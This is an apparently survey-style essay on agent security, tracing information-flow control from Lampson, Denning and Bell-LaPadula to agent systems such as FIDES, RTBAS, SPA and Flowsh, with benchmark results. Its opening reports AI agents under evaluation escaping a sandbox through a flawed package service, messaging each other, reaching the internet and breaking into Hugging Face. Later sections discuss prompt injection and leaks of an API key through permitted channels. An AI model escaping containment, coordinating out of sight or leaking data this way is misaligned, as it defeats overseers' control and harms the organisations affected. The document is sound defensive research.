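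Even a sandbox that its owner has tested can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox its agents escaped from during the evaluations in July. Isolation failed at the shared package service, which let environments without internet access install software. The service had flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

An internal team had seen warning signs in late May, when agents were leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. In early July the service broke down under the agents' activity, and OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. Agents regained internet access within days, and OpenAI uncovered the full extent of the problem only after a security alert on 19 July.

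OpenAI had also run these evaluations without some of its other defences, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that the company lost time by treating the sandbox as sufficient.

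Since then, OpenAI has begun moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and built network controls meant to stop one compromised service from opening access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also investing in automated attacks, run by its own models, to test these defenses continuously. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

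Every service reachable from inside the sandbox is part of the sandbox's boundary. Anderson's rule for programs that bypass the monitor applies to each of them, even an ordinary package server, a shared cache or a logging system. A builder needs to know whether each service fetches things on a caller's behalf, whether one task can store something there that another can read, and what credentials the service holds. Ghosh acknowledges an example of such fetching in Tracekit Box, where the public package server for the Go programming language can pass data on to other hosts.

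*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident shows that containment was incomplete, not that it is hopeless, but concedes that large, general-purpose services are hard to secure. Removing the agent's access to such a service is often easier than securing it. Codex's cloud version, for example, installs packages before the agent starts, so the agent may not need a package server at all.

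### What a permitted channel can carry

Suppose the outage agent runs in a well-built sandbox. It can read the application logs, write in one folder, and contact only Slack and its model provider. A proxy holds its Slack token. The agent copies a log line containing the API key into its message, and the sandbox lets the message through because the agent read a permitted file and contacted a permitted host. The proxy protects the Slack token but not the API key, which the agent read as data in the log.

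Ghosh acknowledges that Tracekit Box controls which hosts the agent contacts but does not check what the agent sends them. Broad domains make the problem worse, because an allowlist entry for github.com covers any repository an attacker has opened there as well as the company's own. Wang and Zheng therefore let builders restrict requests to particular paths within a site, which would exclude the attacker's repository if the proxy can read the traffic. Path restrictions would not help with the Slack message, which goes to the right channel.

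The same gap exists for files, because an agent with write access to a project can delete or sabotage the code there without leaving the sandbox. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes five boundaries in an agent system. Only one is where decisions become executed actions, and the other four separate the agent from its users, its tools, other agents and outside content.

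A builder could divide the outage task so that no single process can access both the logs and the network. Sandlock supports this by giving each stage its own restrictions. One stage would read the logs without a network connection and pass a summary to a second stage, which could post to Slack but not open the logs. However, Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock does not control the content passed between stages. If the first stage includes the key in its summary, the second can still post it.

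## How information-flow control works in ordinary software

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs another company's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job but could also leak it. The *confinement problem* is how to stop the program from passing the data to the company that owns the program. The customer can use wrong answers as evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

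Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as saving the data in the owner's folder or sending the owner a message. Others use *covert channels*, which nobody designed to carry information. For example, one program can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another can detect the pattern from changes in its own speed.

A program that may not call any other program cannot leak, but it also cannot call the operating system to open a file. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The package service in the OpenAI incident was unconfined, and trusting it turned out to be a mistake.

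Ordinary access control decides who may open a file but does not control what happens to the contents afterwards. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that access control protects confidential data only if every program with access never leaks it, and access control cannot identify those programs. Sandboxes have the same limitation, as the outage agent's Slack message showed.

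*Information-flow control* (IFC) lets a program read data but still restricts where the data can go. The system attaches labels to data at its source, carries them along as programs copy and combine the data, and checks them at the sinks.

### Labels, order and join

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the mathematics of such labels. Every file, variable and user has a label, and an order between labels determines where data may go. In the notation most papers now use, A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. Anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B gets the label A ⊔ B, called their *join*, which is the least restrictive label to which both may flow.

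Denning gives the example of a database of medical, financial and criminal records, where a label is a set of these categories. A report that combines a diagnosis with a bank balance has the label {medical} ⊔ {financial} = {medical, financial}. The report may go into a file labelled with all three categories, but not into one labelled {medical}.

A label can also list the people who may read the data, as in *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026). If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a summary of both. The join is the intersection of the two lists, so combining documents can never add readers.

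Suppose a program computes a value from inputs a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b. The store is secure if

label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ⊑ label(b).

If b's label is fixed, the system blocks any store that fails this test. If the label can change, the system raises it until the store passes.

Denning showed that, under a few reasonable assumptions, the labels form a *lattice*, a structure in which any two labels have a join. One assumption is that permissions are transitive, so if a log may flow into a summary, and the summary into a Slack message, then the log may flow into the Slack message. A company that wants to keep the log out of Slack must therefore forbid one of those two steps. Transitivity also lets the system check each step separately, because a sequence of permitted steps never produces a forbidden flow. This is useful in a long pipeline, where no single component handles the whole path.

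### Confidentiality and integrity

The simplest confidentiality lattice has two labels, public and secret, with public ⊑ secret. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed rules for such systems in 1973, with military secrets in mind. A process (a running program) may read an object only if the object's label ⊑ the process's label, and may write to an object only if the process's label ⊑ the object's label. A process labeled secret can therefore read everything but write only to secret files, so it cannot move a secret into a public file, whatever it does internally.

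Kenneth Biba observed that the method used to keep confidential data from the wrong destinations can also protect integrity, by keeping out data from the wrong sources. The integrity labels are trusted and untrusted, with trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data may go anywhere but untrusted data must not influence anything that people rely on.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted direction | Public → secret | Trusted → untrusted |
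| Join of the two labels | Secret | Untrusted |
| The more privileged process | A secret process reads both, writes only secret | A trusted process reads only trusted, writes both |
| The other process | A public process reads only public, writes both | An untrusted process reads both, writes only untrusted |
| Forbidden flow in the outage example | From a log with an API key to a Slack channel | From text an attacker planted in a log to a shell command |

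A system can use both kinds of label at once. A log that contains a key and text from strangers is both secret and untrusted, and each label blocks different actions.

Integrity labels have a limit that confidentiality labels do not share. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a program can damage integrity without any outside influence, by computing the wrong result. When Anthropic's agent tried to delete the wrong job on a cluster, it may have been using only trusted data, such as the user's request and the cluster's list of jobs. If so, an integrity check would not have blocked the deletion.

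### Noninterference

It helps to define separately what read and write rules should achieve. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) define a group of users G as not interfering with another group G′ if nothing members of G do changes what members of G′ see.

In symbols, let w be any sequence of commands from all users, and let p(w) be the same sequence after deleting every command from G. Write ⟦w⟧ᵤ for what user u sees after w. Then G does not interfere with G′ if

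⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦p(w)⟧ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Suppose Ana has secret clearance and Ben does not. Ana creates a secret file, and Ben then gets an error when he tries to create a file with the same name. Without Ana's command, Ben would get no error. Ana has interfered with Ben even though he never opened her file, and she could use a series of such files as a covert channel to send him a message. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* describe Bell and LaPadula's rules as generally weaker than noninterference because they do not stop covert channels.

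For a single program, the security definition compares two runs that start with the same public inputs but different secrets. The program is secure if an attacker who sees only the public outputs can never tell the runs apart. Because this requires comparing two runs, observing only one cannot show that the program is secure.

Noninterference can be too strict. In an example from the Purdue slides, the system combines a secret message with a secret random string and sends the result to a public user, who learns nothing about the message without knowing the string. The system still violates noninterference, because what the public user receives depends on what the secret users did. A system that strictly enforced noninterference would have to forbid ordinary encryption and many other harmless releases.

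### A leak through code that does not run

Secrets can also leak without any instruction that copies them. Denning gives an example by Fenton, here in simpler notation, in which `a` is a secret that is either true or false:

```
b = c = false
if not a: c = true
if not c: b = true
```

At the end, `b` always equals `a`. Suppose a dynamic tracker updates labels as the program runs and marks a variable secret when the program changes it in a branch that depends on a secret.

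| Value of `a` | Second line | Third line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Does not set `c`, which stays false and public | Sets `b` to true; the condition is public, so `b` stays public | `b` is true and public |
| False | Sets `c` to true and marks it secret | Does not set `b` | `b` is false and public |

This is an *implicit flow*, in which information passes through the program's choice of which branch to run. The tracker misses it because it raises a variable's label only when an assignment to that variable runs. When `a` is true, `c` reveals the secret by staying false, but no assignment to `c` runs, so its label doesn't change. Many trackers follow only direct copies and would miss even `if a: b = true`.

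A compiler can do better because it can analyse the branch that doesn't run. Denning had the compiler add an instruction after the second line to mark `c` secret whether or not the assignment ran. A system without a compiler can treat everything after a secret-dependent branch as secret, which is safe but very restrictive.

### Static checking, dynamic tracking and operating-system labels

Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), moved the whole check into the compiler. Jif, an extension of Java, takes this approach. Programmers include labels in variables' types, and the compiler rejects a program if secret data could reach a public variable, even by an implicit path.

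Sabelfeld and Myers say static checking adds little or no run-time overhead. It also prevents a leak that can occur when violations are refused at run time. An untrusted program can trigger a violation or not depending on a secret, which reveals the secret to anyone who reads the error log. A compiler rejects the program before it has any secrets to leak. Jif's main drawback is the time it takes programmers, since existing Java code has no labels and may need restructuring before it passes.

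TaintDroid was a modified version of Android that tracked private data, such as location and phone identifiers, through existing apps and reported when the data reached the network. It labeled individual variables inside an app, and used coarser labels for messages between apps and for files.

The 2010 version of *TaintDroid* slowed a compute-heavy benchmark by 14%. *TaintDroid* (Enck et al., 2014) reports a slowdown of 18% for a later version, or 32% with Android's just-in-time compiler switched on. The compiler speeds up the rest of the work, so tracking takes a larger share of the time. Users would hardly have noticed these slowdowns. Setting up a phone call took 197 milliseconds instead of 171, and taking a picture took less than 1% longer. Messages between apps slowed more, by 35% for the smallest messages tested and 230% for the largest.

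In the 2010 tests, 15 of 30 popular apps sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers without clear consent. Four of them sent it in a binary format that a simple pattern scanner would probably have missed. TaintDroid caught it because it followed the data from the location sensor, without having to recognise it on the way out. This is the main advantage of labels over the output filters that companies already use. But TaintDroid tracked only direct copies, and Enck and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious app could evade it with implicit flows. It also lost track of data that left the phone and came back in a reply.

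Other systems attach labels to whole processes and files. HiStar was a new operating system built around such labels. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues report in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (2006) that it had no all-powerful administrator account and no fully trusted code outside the kernel. They also report that it ran a Unix-like environment with "acceptable performance". Flume brought process labels to Linux, so developers could keep their usual languages and tools. Its reference monitor checked communication over pipes, sockets and files.

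A process label covers everything the process does. The operating system checks every output against that label, so it does not need to understand the program, and implicit flows inside the program cannot escape a fixed label. But a process that handles one secret and a thousand public records gets one label for all of them. *Laminar*, a later system, combined language-level and operating-system labels because language-level labels did not protect files and sockets, and operating systems tracked data inside a program inefficiently.

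| System | What has a label | Implicit flows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jif | Each variable | The compiler checks them | Programmers have to add labels and often restructure code |
| TaintDroid | Variables, messages and files | Missed | 14–32% on compute-heavy tests |
| HiStar | Processes and files | Confined by the process label | Moving to a new operating system |
| Flume | Processes and files | Confined by the process label | Coarse labels, plus a monitor between programs and the system |

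### Label creep

Joins can only make labels more restrictive. A program that reads many sources therefore accumulates restrictions until it can hardly do anything, a problem known as *label creep*. If the outage agent's process is labeled secret when it reads the log, its note, its Slack message and even a one-word reply that it has finished are also labeled secret. People without clearance can't see them, although most contain nothing sensitive.

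One badly chosen label can make a tracker useless, and TaintDroid provides a small but clear example. One of the identifiers it tracked, the IMSI, identifies a mobile subscriber and begins with codes for the country and network. Android uses those codes in many routine settings, so the label spread to whole messages and then to unrelated data. The IMSI was the only source that caused false alarms, and Enck and colleagues switched off tracking for it in their experiments.

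One fix is to lower the label again after the sensitive step, but Sabelfeld and Myers warn that doing so at run time can reopen the leak through implicit flows. A compiler can sometimes show that lowering the label after a branch is safe, because the code that follows runs whichever way the branch goes. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulate label creep among agents and list two other traditional remedies. Developers can split the work into smaller compartments, so that fewer components touch the secret, or relax labels deliberately.

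### Declassification and endorsement

Almost every useful program needs *declassification*, the deliberate relaxing of a confidentiality label. A login page, for example, reveals something about a secret password whenever it rejects a guess. In the outage case, a program could remove every key from the agent's summary and mark the result as fit for the engineers' channel. The security of the whole system would then depend on that program, so it should be small enough to check. Jif lets the owners of data declassify it without going through a central authority.

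*Endorsement* deliberately raises an integrity label. For example, a program might mark a delivery date from an untrusted web page as trusted after checking that it is a valid date within the next month. The date could still be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction. Endorsing a whole paragraph would be much riskier, because no comparable test exists for its content.

Both operations are attractive targets. An attacker who cannot read a secret may still be able to influence what the program declassifies, for example by making it select a private file for publication. *Robust declassification* means an attacker can't influence the release. Kim and colleagues express it as a rule that permits a release if either every recipient may read the data or only trusted information influenced the decision to send it.

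| Influences on the decision | All recipients may read the data | Some recipients may not |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted | Allow | Allow, as a deliberate release |
| Some untrusted | Allow | Block |

The top right cell lets a user send a private report to a new client, but it also allows accidental leaks. If the company labels its application logs as trusted, the outage agent can post the API key in Slack by mistake, and the rule treats the post as a deliberate release. Labelling the logs untrusted would block the message. A builder who worries about mistakes as much as attacks should enforce the confidentiality rule separately and have someone approve exceptions.

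### Why full IFC stayed rare

Thirty years after Lampson's note, Sabelfeld and Myers wrote that research on the problem had had "relatively little impact" on commercial systems. The US Department of Defense had prescribed run-time labels for secure systems, but Sabelfeld and Myers judged that approach too restrictive for general use, largely because of label creep. According to a research grant description on Grantome, the military used information-flow control, but the work of adding it to existing operating systems was slow and often fell behind ordinary commercial software.

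The manual work seems to have been a bigger obstacle than speed. Jif's checks added almost no overhead at run time, and TaintDroid's overhead was tolerable on a 2010 phone. But somebody had to decide on labels, add them to software written without them, and work out every legitimate exception. Enck and colleagues say that languages with built-in flow control are often incompatible with the design of older software.

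Limited forms of information-flow control avoided much of that work. Taint tracking against SQL injection needs one integrity label, for text that came from a user, and one check, where the program sends a command to the database. Enck and colleagues list versions for Java and PHP, some of which work without changes to the application. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts this kind of taint tracking among the established defences for databases. Taint tracking can ignore most implicit flows here because the application's programmer is usually careless rather than hostile, and an attacker who controls only the input cannot rewrite the program's branches.

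Converting existing software is less of an obstacle with agents, because the model writes new code for each task. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes programs in Haskell, whose types can restrict what a program does, and the programs run only if they pass the type checker. One of the paper's case studies reuses LIO, an existing IFC library for Haskell, without modification. The model itself is harder to label, because it mixes everything it reads.

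## Tracking labels through a language model

A tracker for ordinary software can follow data because the program's statements show which values go into each result. A language model has no such statements. It produces each token from everything in its *context*, the text that makes up its current prompt, so any earlier token may have influenced any later one. The only label that is certain to be safe for an output is the join of all the labels in the context:

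label(output) = label(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ),

where m₁ to mₙ are the messages in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls anything more precise an open problem. Under this rule, a single untrusted web page makes everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted. DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026), a project page from a research group at Columbia University, uses the term "taint explosion" for this. It is label creep, but an agent can reach the worst case with its first read.

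### The outage agent with two labels

Suppose the outage agent's company gives each piece of data a trust label and a readers label, which lists who may see it. The user's request is trusted, and anyone may read it. The log is untrusted because it records text that visitors typed into the service. Only the operations team may read the log, but the Slack channel also includes engineers from other teams.

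Under the company's two rules, the agent may run shell commands only when its context is trusted, and may write or send data only to places where everyone with access is allowed to read that data.

| Step | Context label when the agent acts | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Post "Investigating" in Slack | Trusted; anyone | Allowed |
| Read the log | Trusted; anyone | Allowed, and the context becomes untrusted; operations team only |
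| Run a command to summarise the failures | Untrusted; operations team | Blocked, because the context is untrusted |
| Write the note in the operations folder | Untrusted; operations team | Allowed |
| Post the diagnosis in Slack | Untrusted; operations team | Blocked, because other engineers would see it |
| Post "Finished" in Slack | Untrusted; operations team | Blocked for the same reason |

These rules keep the API key out of Slack, which the sandbox could not do. They work even if the agent encodes or paraphrases the key, because the check uses only the label, not the text. For the same reason, they also block a diagnosis that doesn't contain the key, and even the word "Finished". The first Slack message gets through only because the agent sent it before reading the log. The blocked shell command is a bigger problem for the user, because the agent needed it to do the job.

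### One label for the whole context

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system built around this rule. FIDES attaches labels to messages and tool results, and one result can have different labels in different fields, such as the sender and the body of an email. Whenever the agent reads something, FIDES updates a single label for the whole context:

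context label ← context label ⊔ label of the new message.

In the simplest version, everything the model writes next gets the context label, including its choice of tool and every argument. Before the tool runs, ordinary code checks those labels against a policy. The policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. The result gets the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool used, so an agent cannot remove a label by saving data to a file and reading it back.

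The formal guarantee is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*. Take two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, and write d₁ ≈ d₂. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of the calls an agent made when it started from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every such d₂.

Under this definition, if the same calls had run on different secrets, the public data would have come out the same. The definition holds the calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose a tool takes no arguments and refreshes a public status page. An agent that calls it only when the log contains a key reveals one bit, and the definition permits this. The guarantee also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and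 it doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages.

Costa and colleagues deliberately chose a property weaker than noninterference, because noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. TaintDroid made the same compromise for phone apps, although those apps could not be induced to leak by instructions in the data they read.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an agent without checks. With the checks on, none did. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted a few successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and found calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it permitted, and changes to text that did not alter what the agent did. The cost was in ordinary work, measured here as benign utility:

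| AgentDojo environment | No checks | Context label with checks | Full FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The plain context label cut the average across the four environments from 84% to 42%. Travel tasks avoided this drop because many of their tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. The rule blocks many of the bank's tasks because they require the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. Full FIDES recovers some of the lost work by hiding untrusted results from the model in variables, as a similar system called CaMeL does. GPT-4o sometimes handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the advantage of full FIDES over the plain context label grew from 8 points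 to 16.

The labels in this test also matched the attacks unusually well, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has no such list of where its attackers will write. To label who may read an email, they suggest using its sender and recipients, but someone may have forwarded it to others. If a label is wrong, the software will make the wrong decision even if it enforces the label reliably.

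### Counting only the inputs that mattered

The message "Finished" doesn't depend on the log, so a tracker that could establish this would let it through. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis* (2024), as Costa and colleagues summarise it, looks for a smaller set of messages that leads the model to a similar response. The model then generates the response again from that set alone. The new response can have the smaller set's label because the model wrote it without seeing the other messages.

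*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen et al., 2025) estimates that the number of model calls needed to try every subset grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An optimised version still needs 16–64 extra calls for a typical lattice with four to six levels. The paper also notes that the method labels a single response and has no rules for tool calls or check against a policy. *RTBAS* presents a competing method, but both objections matter for an agent that may make hundreds of calls in one task.

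RTBAS replaces the search with a *dependency screener*, which predicts the relevant parts of the context before the model writes anything. One version uses a second language model to make this prediction. The other runs the text through a small open model and uses its attention scores to measure how strongly each part affects the output. A small neural network then uses those measurements to classify each part as relevant or not, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

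A 19% error rate would be unacceptable if the labels depended on the screener alone, so RTBAS joins the labels of the parts the screener selects and masks any part of the context whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. If the screener wrongly leaves out the log, the agent can't see it and may do the job badly, but it can't copy the key. Wrongly including the log leads to an unnecessary confirmation request for the user. Masking leaves a small gap because the screener reads everything, and its choice of what to mask could reveal something about the masked text.

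Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies and reduced utility under attack by less than 2%. In their own test of accidental leaks, RTBAS ran the same tool calls without confirmation as an ideal tracker would have, except in one task.

Better screening cannot remove a dependency that the task requires. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to look up a cake recipe and buy the unusual ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted web page, so RTBAS requires the user's confirmation before the purchase. Similarly, the outage diagnosis has to come from the log, so even a perfect screener would give it the log's label.

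### Measuring how much an input mattered

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. *GIF* (2026), short for geometric information flow, makes such an estimate for a chosen span of input text, such as one paragraph of a web page. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF estimates how much a small change in the span's embeddings would change the model's output, and expresses this as *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

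Calculating this exactly is infeasible for a large model, so GIF approximates the model near its actual input as a simple channel with Gaussian noise. It can then estimate the score from the model's Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input, without building the whole table. A proof checked in the Lean proof language shows that, under mild assumptions, the score is an upper bound on the true local flow.

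The guarantee is local, meaning it covers only small changes to the text the agent read. An attacker who replaces a harmless sentence with an instruction makes a large change, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Someone also has to decide how much influence untrusted text may have. A yes or no from an untrusted email carries at most one bit, but that is enough to decide whether the agent sends a payment.

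GIF found nearly all the harmful flows in tests of prompt injection and privacy leaks, according to DAPLab. When a small language model sorted the flagged flows into harmful and harmless, the combination matched or beat GPT-5.5 as a judge, at up to 81 times lower token cost. The combination again relies on a model's judgement for the final decision.

The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model through an API do not have. DAPLab reports that scores from small open models carried over to models up to 200 times larger, including models from other families. This makes GIF more practical, but the proof applies only to the model that GIF measures.

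### Labels that last beyond one session

A context label disappears when the session ends, but the data may remain. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice, and the new session starts with a trusted context. If the system stored the account number without its label, the agent can send the payment to the attacker without reading any malicious instruction.

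SPA stores each result as a value, its label, and a short description that the model wrote before any tool ran. In later sessions, the planning model can see only the description. When the plan retrieves the value, SPA restores the original label with it, so an account number that was untrusted when stored remains untrusted.

Before the agent does anything, the model has to write a complete plan in a small language with steps for retrieving data, calling tools, branching and repeating. A second model, which has no access to tools, can process untrusted text while the plan runs, but its output keeps the labels of its input. Ordinary code works out the labels for the whole plan in advance, including both sides of every branch. A step that depends on an untrusted condition counts as untrusted, which restores the protection against implicit flows that Denning's compiler provided. A plan to post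 a summary of the log in the wide Slack channel would fail before the agent had opened the log.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own version of it, which splits the same 97 tasks into several requests with saved results:

| Test | Benign utility without label checks | With label checks | Attack success without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
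| Several linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks cut the useful work done by nearly half and prevented almost no additional attacks, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. This comparison probably understates what the labels can prevent. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack mostly tries to redirect the agent immediately and hardly tests delayed attacks like the one on the invoice. When they let the later planner read saved values directly, attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%, which suggests that few of the injected instructions worked through memory.

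With the checks on, 53% of the single-request runs stopped at the label check, usually because a plan used an untrusted result in an action that required trusted data. Girrens and Wang suggest setting requirements for each argument separately. A payment could then require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted reference line.

### Labels for shell commands

In the earlier example, the outage agent's command to summarise the log failed the trust check, although it would only have read a file and printed some lines. The check had to happen before the command ran, and nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do. Flowsh, the shell that Kim and colleagues built at Microsoft, runs the command in a sandbox and checks its effects.

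A monitor in the operating system records the files that the command opens, and a proxy records the servers it contacts. Flowsh then calculates a label for the command c:

label(c) = context label ⊔ labels of the files it opened ⊔ labels of the servers it contacted.

If the agent passes in hidden variables, their labels join as well. The command's file changes go into a temporary layer, and Flowsh applies them after the command finishes if the label permits. Flowsh has to check network requests before they leave, using the label at that moment, because it cannot take them back. It would now run the summary command without asking for approval, since the command writes only to the screen or the task's own folder. If a command tried to send the same summary to an outside server, the proxy would block the request.

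Flowsh stores each file's label in the file system, attached to the file, so the label survives a new session or a restart. The agent's note on how to fix the outage would still have the log's restrictions next month. Commands inside the sandbox cannot change these labels.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-6.2 Sol to run 17 office and research tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, three times each. Each system asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that a call was safe, and a simulated approver always answered correctly.

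| System | Office and research: completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench: completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that permits everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Context label only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Monitoring what commands do made the biggest difference on Terminal-Bench, where the plain context label required approval for every shell command. A separate test assumed that the attacker wrote all of the model's outputs once the model had read the attacker's text. With nobody available to approve anything, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached the model, while the permissive sandbox blocked none of 51. This result is better evidence than most AgentDojo results because it does not depend on how well a particular model resists injection.

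The remaining difficulty was mostly in tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data. Flowsh completed all 24 runs of the other office and research tasks, with or without an approver. It completed 21 of the 27 runs of the combined-data tasks with an approver and only six without one. The outage task is one of these, so a company should expect to keep an approver available for it.

These results use robust declassification, so accidental leaks from a trusted context can go through. Kim and colleagues say that builders can catch the model's own mistakes by removing the exception for trusted contexts, but this may mean more approvals and fewer completed tasks.

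Flowsh also tracks labels imprecisely within a command. Opening a file counts as reading all of it, and a file that the command wrote before opening a secret still gets the secret's label. Everything from one website has the same label, which suits a package server better than GitHub. Flowsh stops all of a command's processes when the command ends, so it cannot run a server in the background, which caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench. A shell call took 412–982 milliseconds, compared with 61–78 in the permissive sandbox. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer, which a user would notice but could probably accept.

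### Auditing flows after the event

An auditor can work more slowly than a system that has to decide before each action. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which goes through the records of a finished run and looks for untrusted data that reached a sensitive tool. It looks for three kinds of flow:

| Flow | Example | How NeuroTaint looks for it |
|---|---|---|
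| Copied or reworded content | A private medical note reappears in a memo in different words | Compares the tool's arguments with the source |
| Influence on a decision | A search result persuades the agent to send its work to an outside server | Asks what would have happened without the source |
| Reuse from memory | A confidential forecast saved on Monday appears in Thursday's report | Stores labels with the memory, then applies the other two tests |

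To find copied content, NeuroTaint first looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared strings of characters, and then for similar meaning. It also compares the source piece by piece, because one malicious sentence in a long web page has little effect on the similarity of the whole page. KAIROS matches values in a related way, and deliberately disguised content could evade either system.

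If NeuroTaint finds no matching content, it uses a counterfactual test. It replaces the suspect source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and gives a judge model both versions of the history. The judge predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call. This takes far less computation than running the agent again several times, but the agent is never rerun to check the prediction. The confidence score also comes from the judge.

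Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that they built across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data reaches the sensitive tool in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline built on FIDES. F1 combines *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) with *recall* (the share of real flows that the system finds).

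The gap is weaker evidence about FIDES than it seems. A detector that raised an alarm in every scenario would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667, which is better than the baseline's. The baseline found only 60% of the cases in which the agent copied a marker exactly, and it raised no alarms on four of the frameworks. A context label should catch every flow of this kind within a session, because it marks everything after the untrusted read. Cai and colleagues seem to have tested a narrower method that looks for known paths between tools.

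The false alarms are more informative. The baseline flagged 106 of the 200 scenarios without a flow, and NeuroTaint flagged 16. A context label is bound to produce many false alarms because it counts every possible influence as a real one. The two systems scored almost identically on two older benchmarks, which test whether an action was unsafe.

NeuroTaint's score also depends on the agent's model. It fell to 0.678 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop partly to attacks that the stronger model stopped before they reached a tool, because the benchmark still counts those attacks as flows to be found.

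FIDES can block the Slack message, while NeuroTaint can trace the message to the log the next morning. That helps the company decide which keys to cancel and find where the labels are too loose. Even on its developers' own benchmark, NeuroTaint has a recall of 0.935, so it misses about one flow in 15.

### Programs and models compared

| Technique from ordinary software | With a language model | What happens to it |
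|---|---|---|
| Lattices and joins | The mathematics is the same | Carries over |
| One label for a whole process | The context label does the same job | Carries over, with faster label creep |
| Checks at sinks | Tool calls, file changes and network requests are all suitable places | Carries over |
| Labels stored with files | Flowsh and SPA keep them between sessions | Carries over |
| Labels on individual variables | Screeners and influence scores estimate what mattered | Becomes approximate |
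| Noninterference between two runs | The same input can give different outputs, so a guarantee has to compare probabilities | Becomes approximate |
| Endorsement by a small checking program | Works for a date or a number, but no such program can vouch for free text | Works only for simple values |
| Static checking of every branch | Works on a plan or program that the model writes | Fails on the model itself |
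| Ignoring implicit flows when the programmer is honest | The attacker's text can choose the agent's next action | Fails |

The techniques that carry over all treat the model as a black box, as HiStar and Flume treated a process. A context label is just as coarse as their process labels. Flowsh reduces this coarseness by giving each command its own label, though a command still starts with the label of the agent's context.

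Noninterference needs a new definition because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Two runs with the same secrets can differ, so a difference between runs no longer proves a leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of programs that call language models, therefore gives a probabilistic guarantee. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

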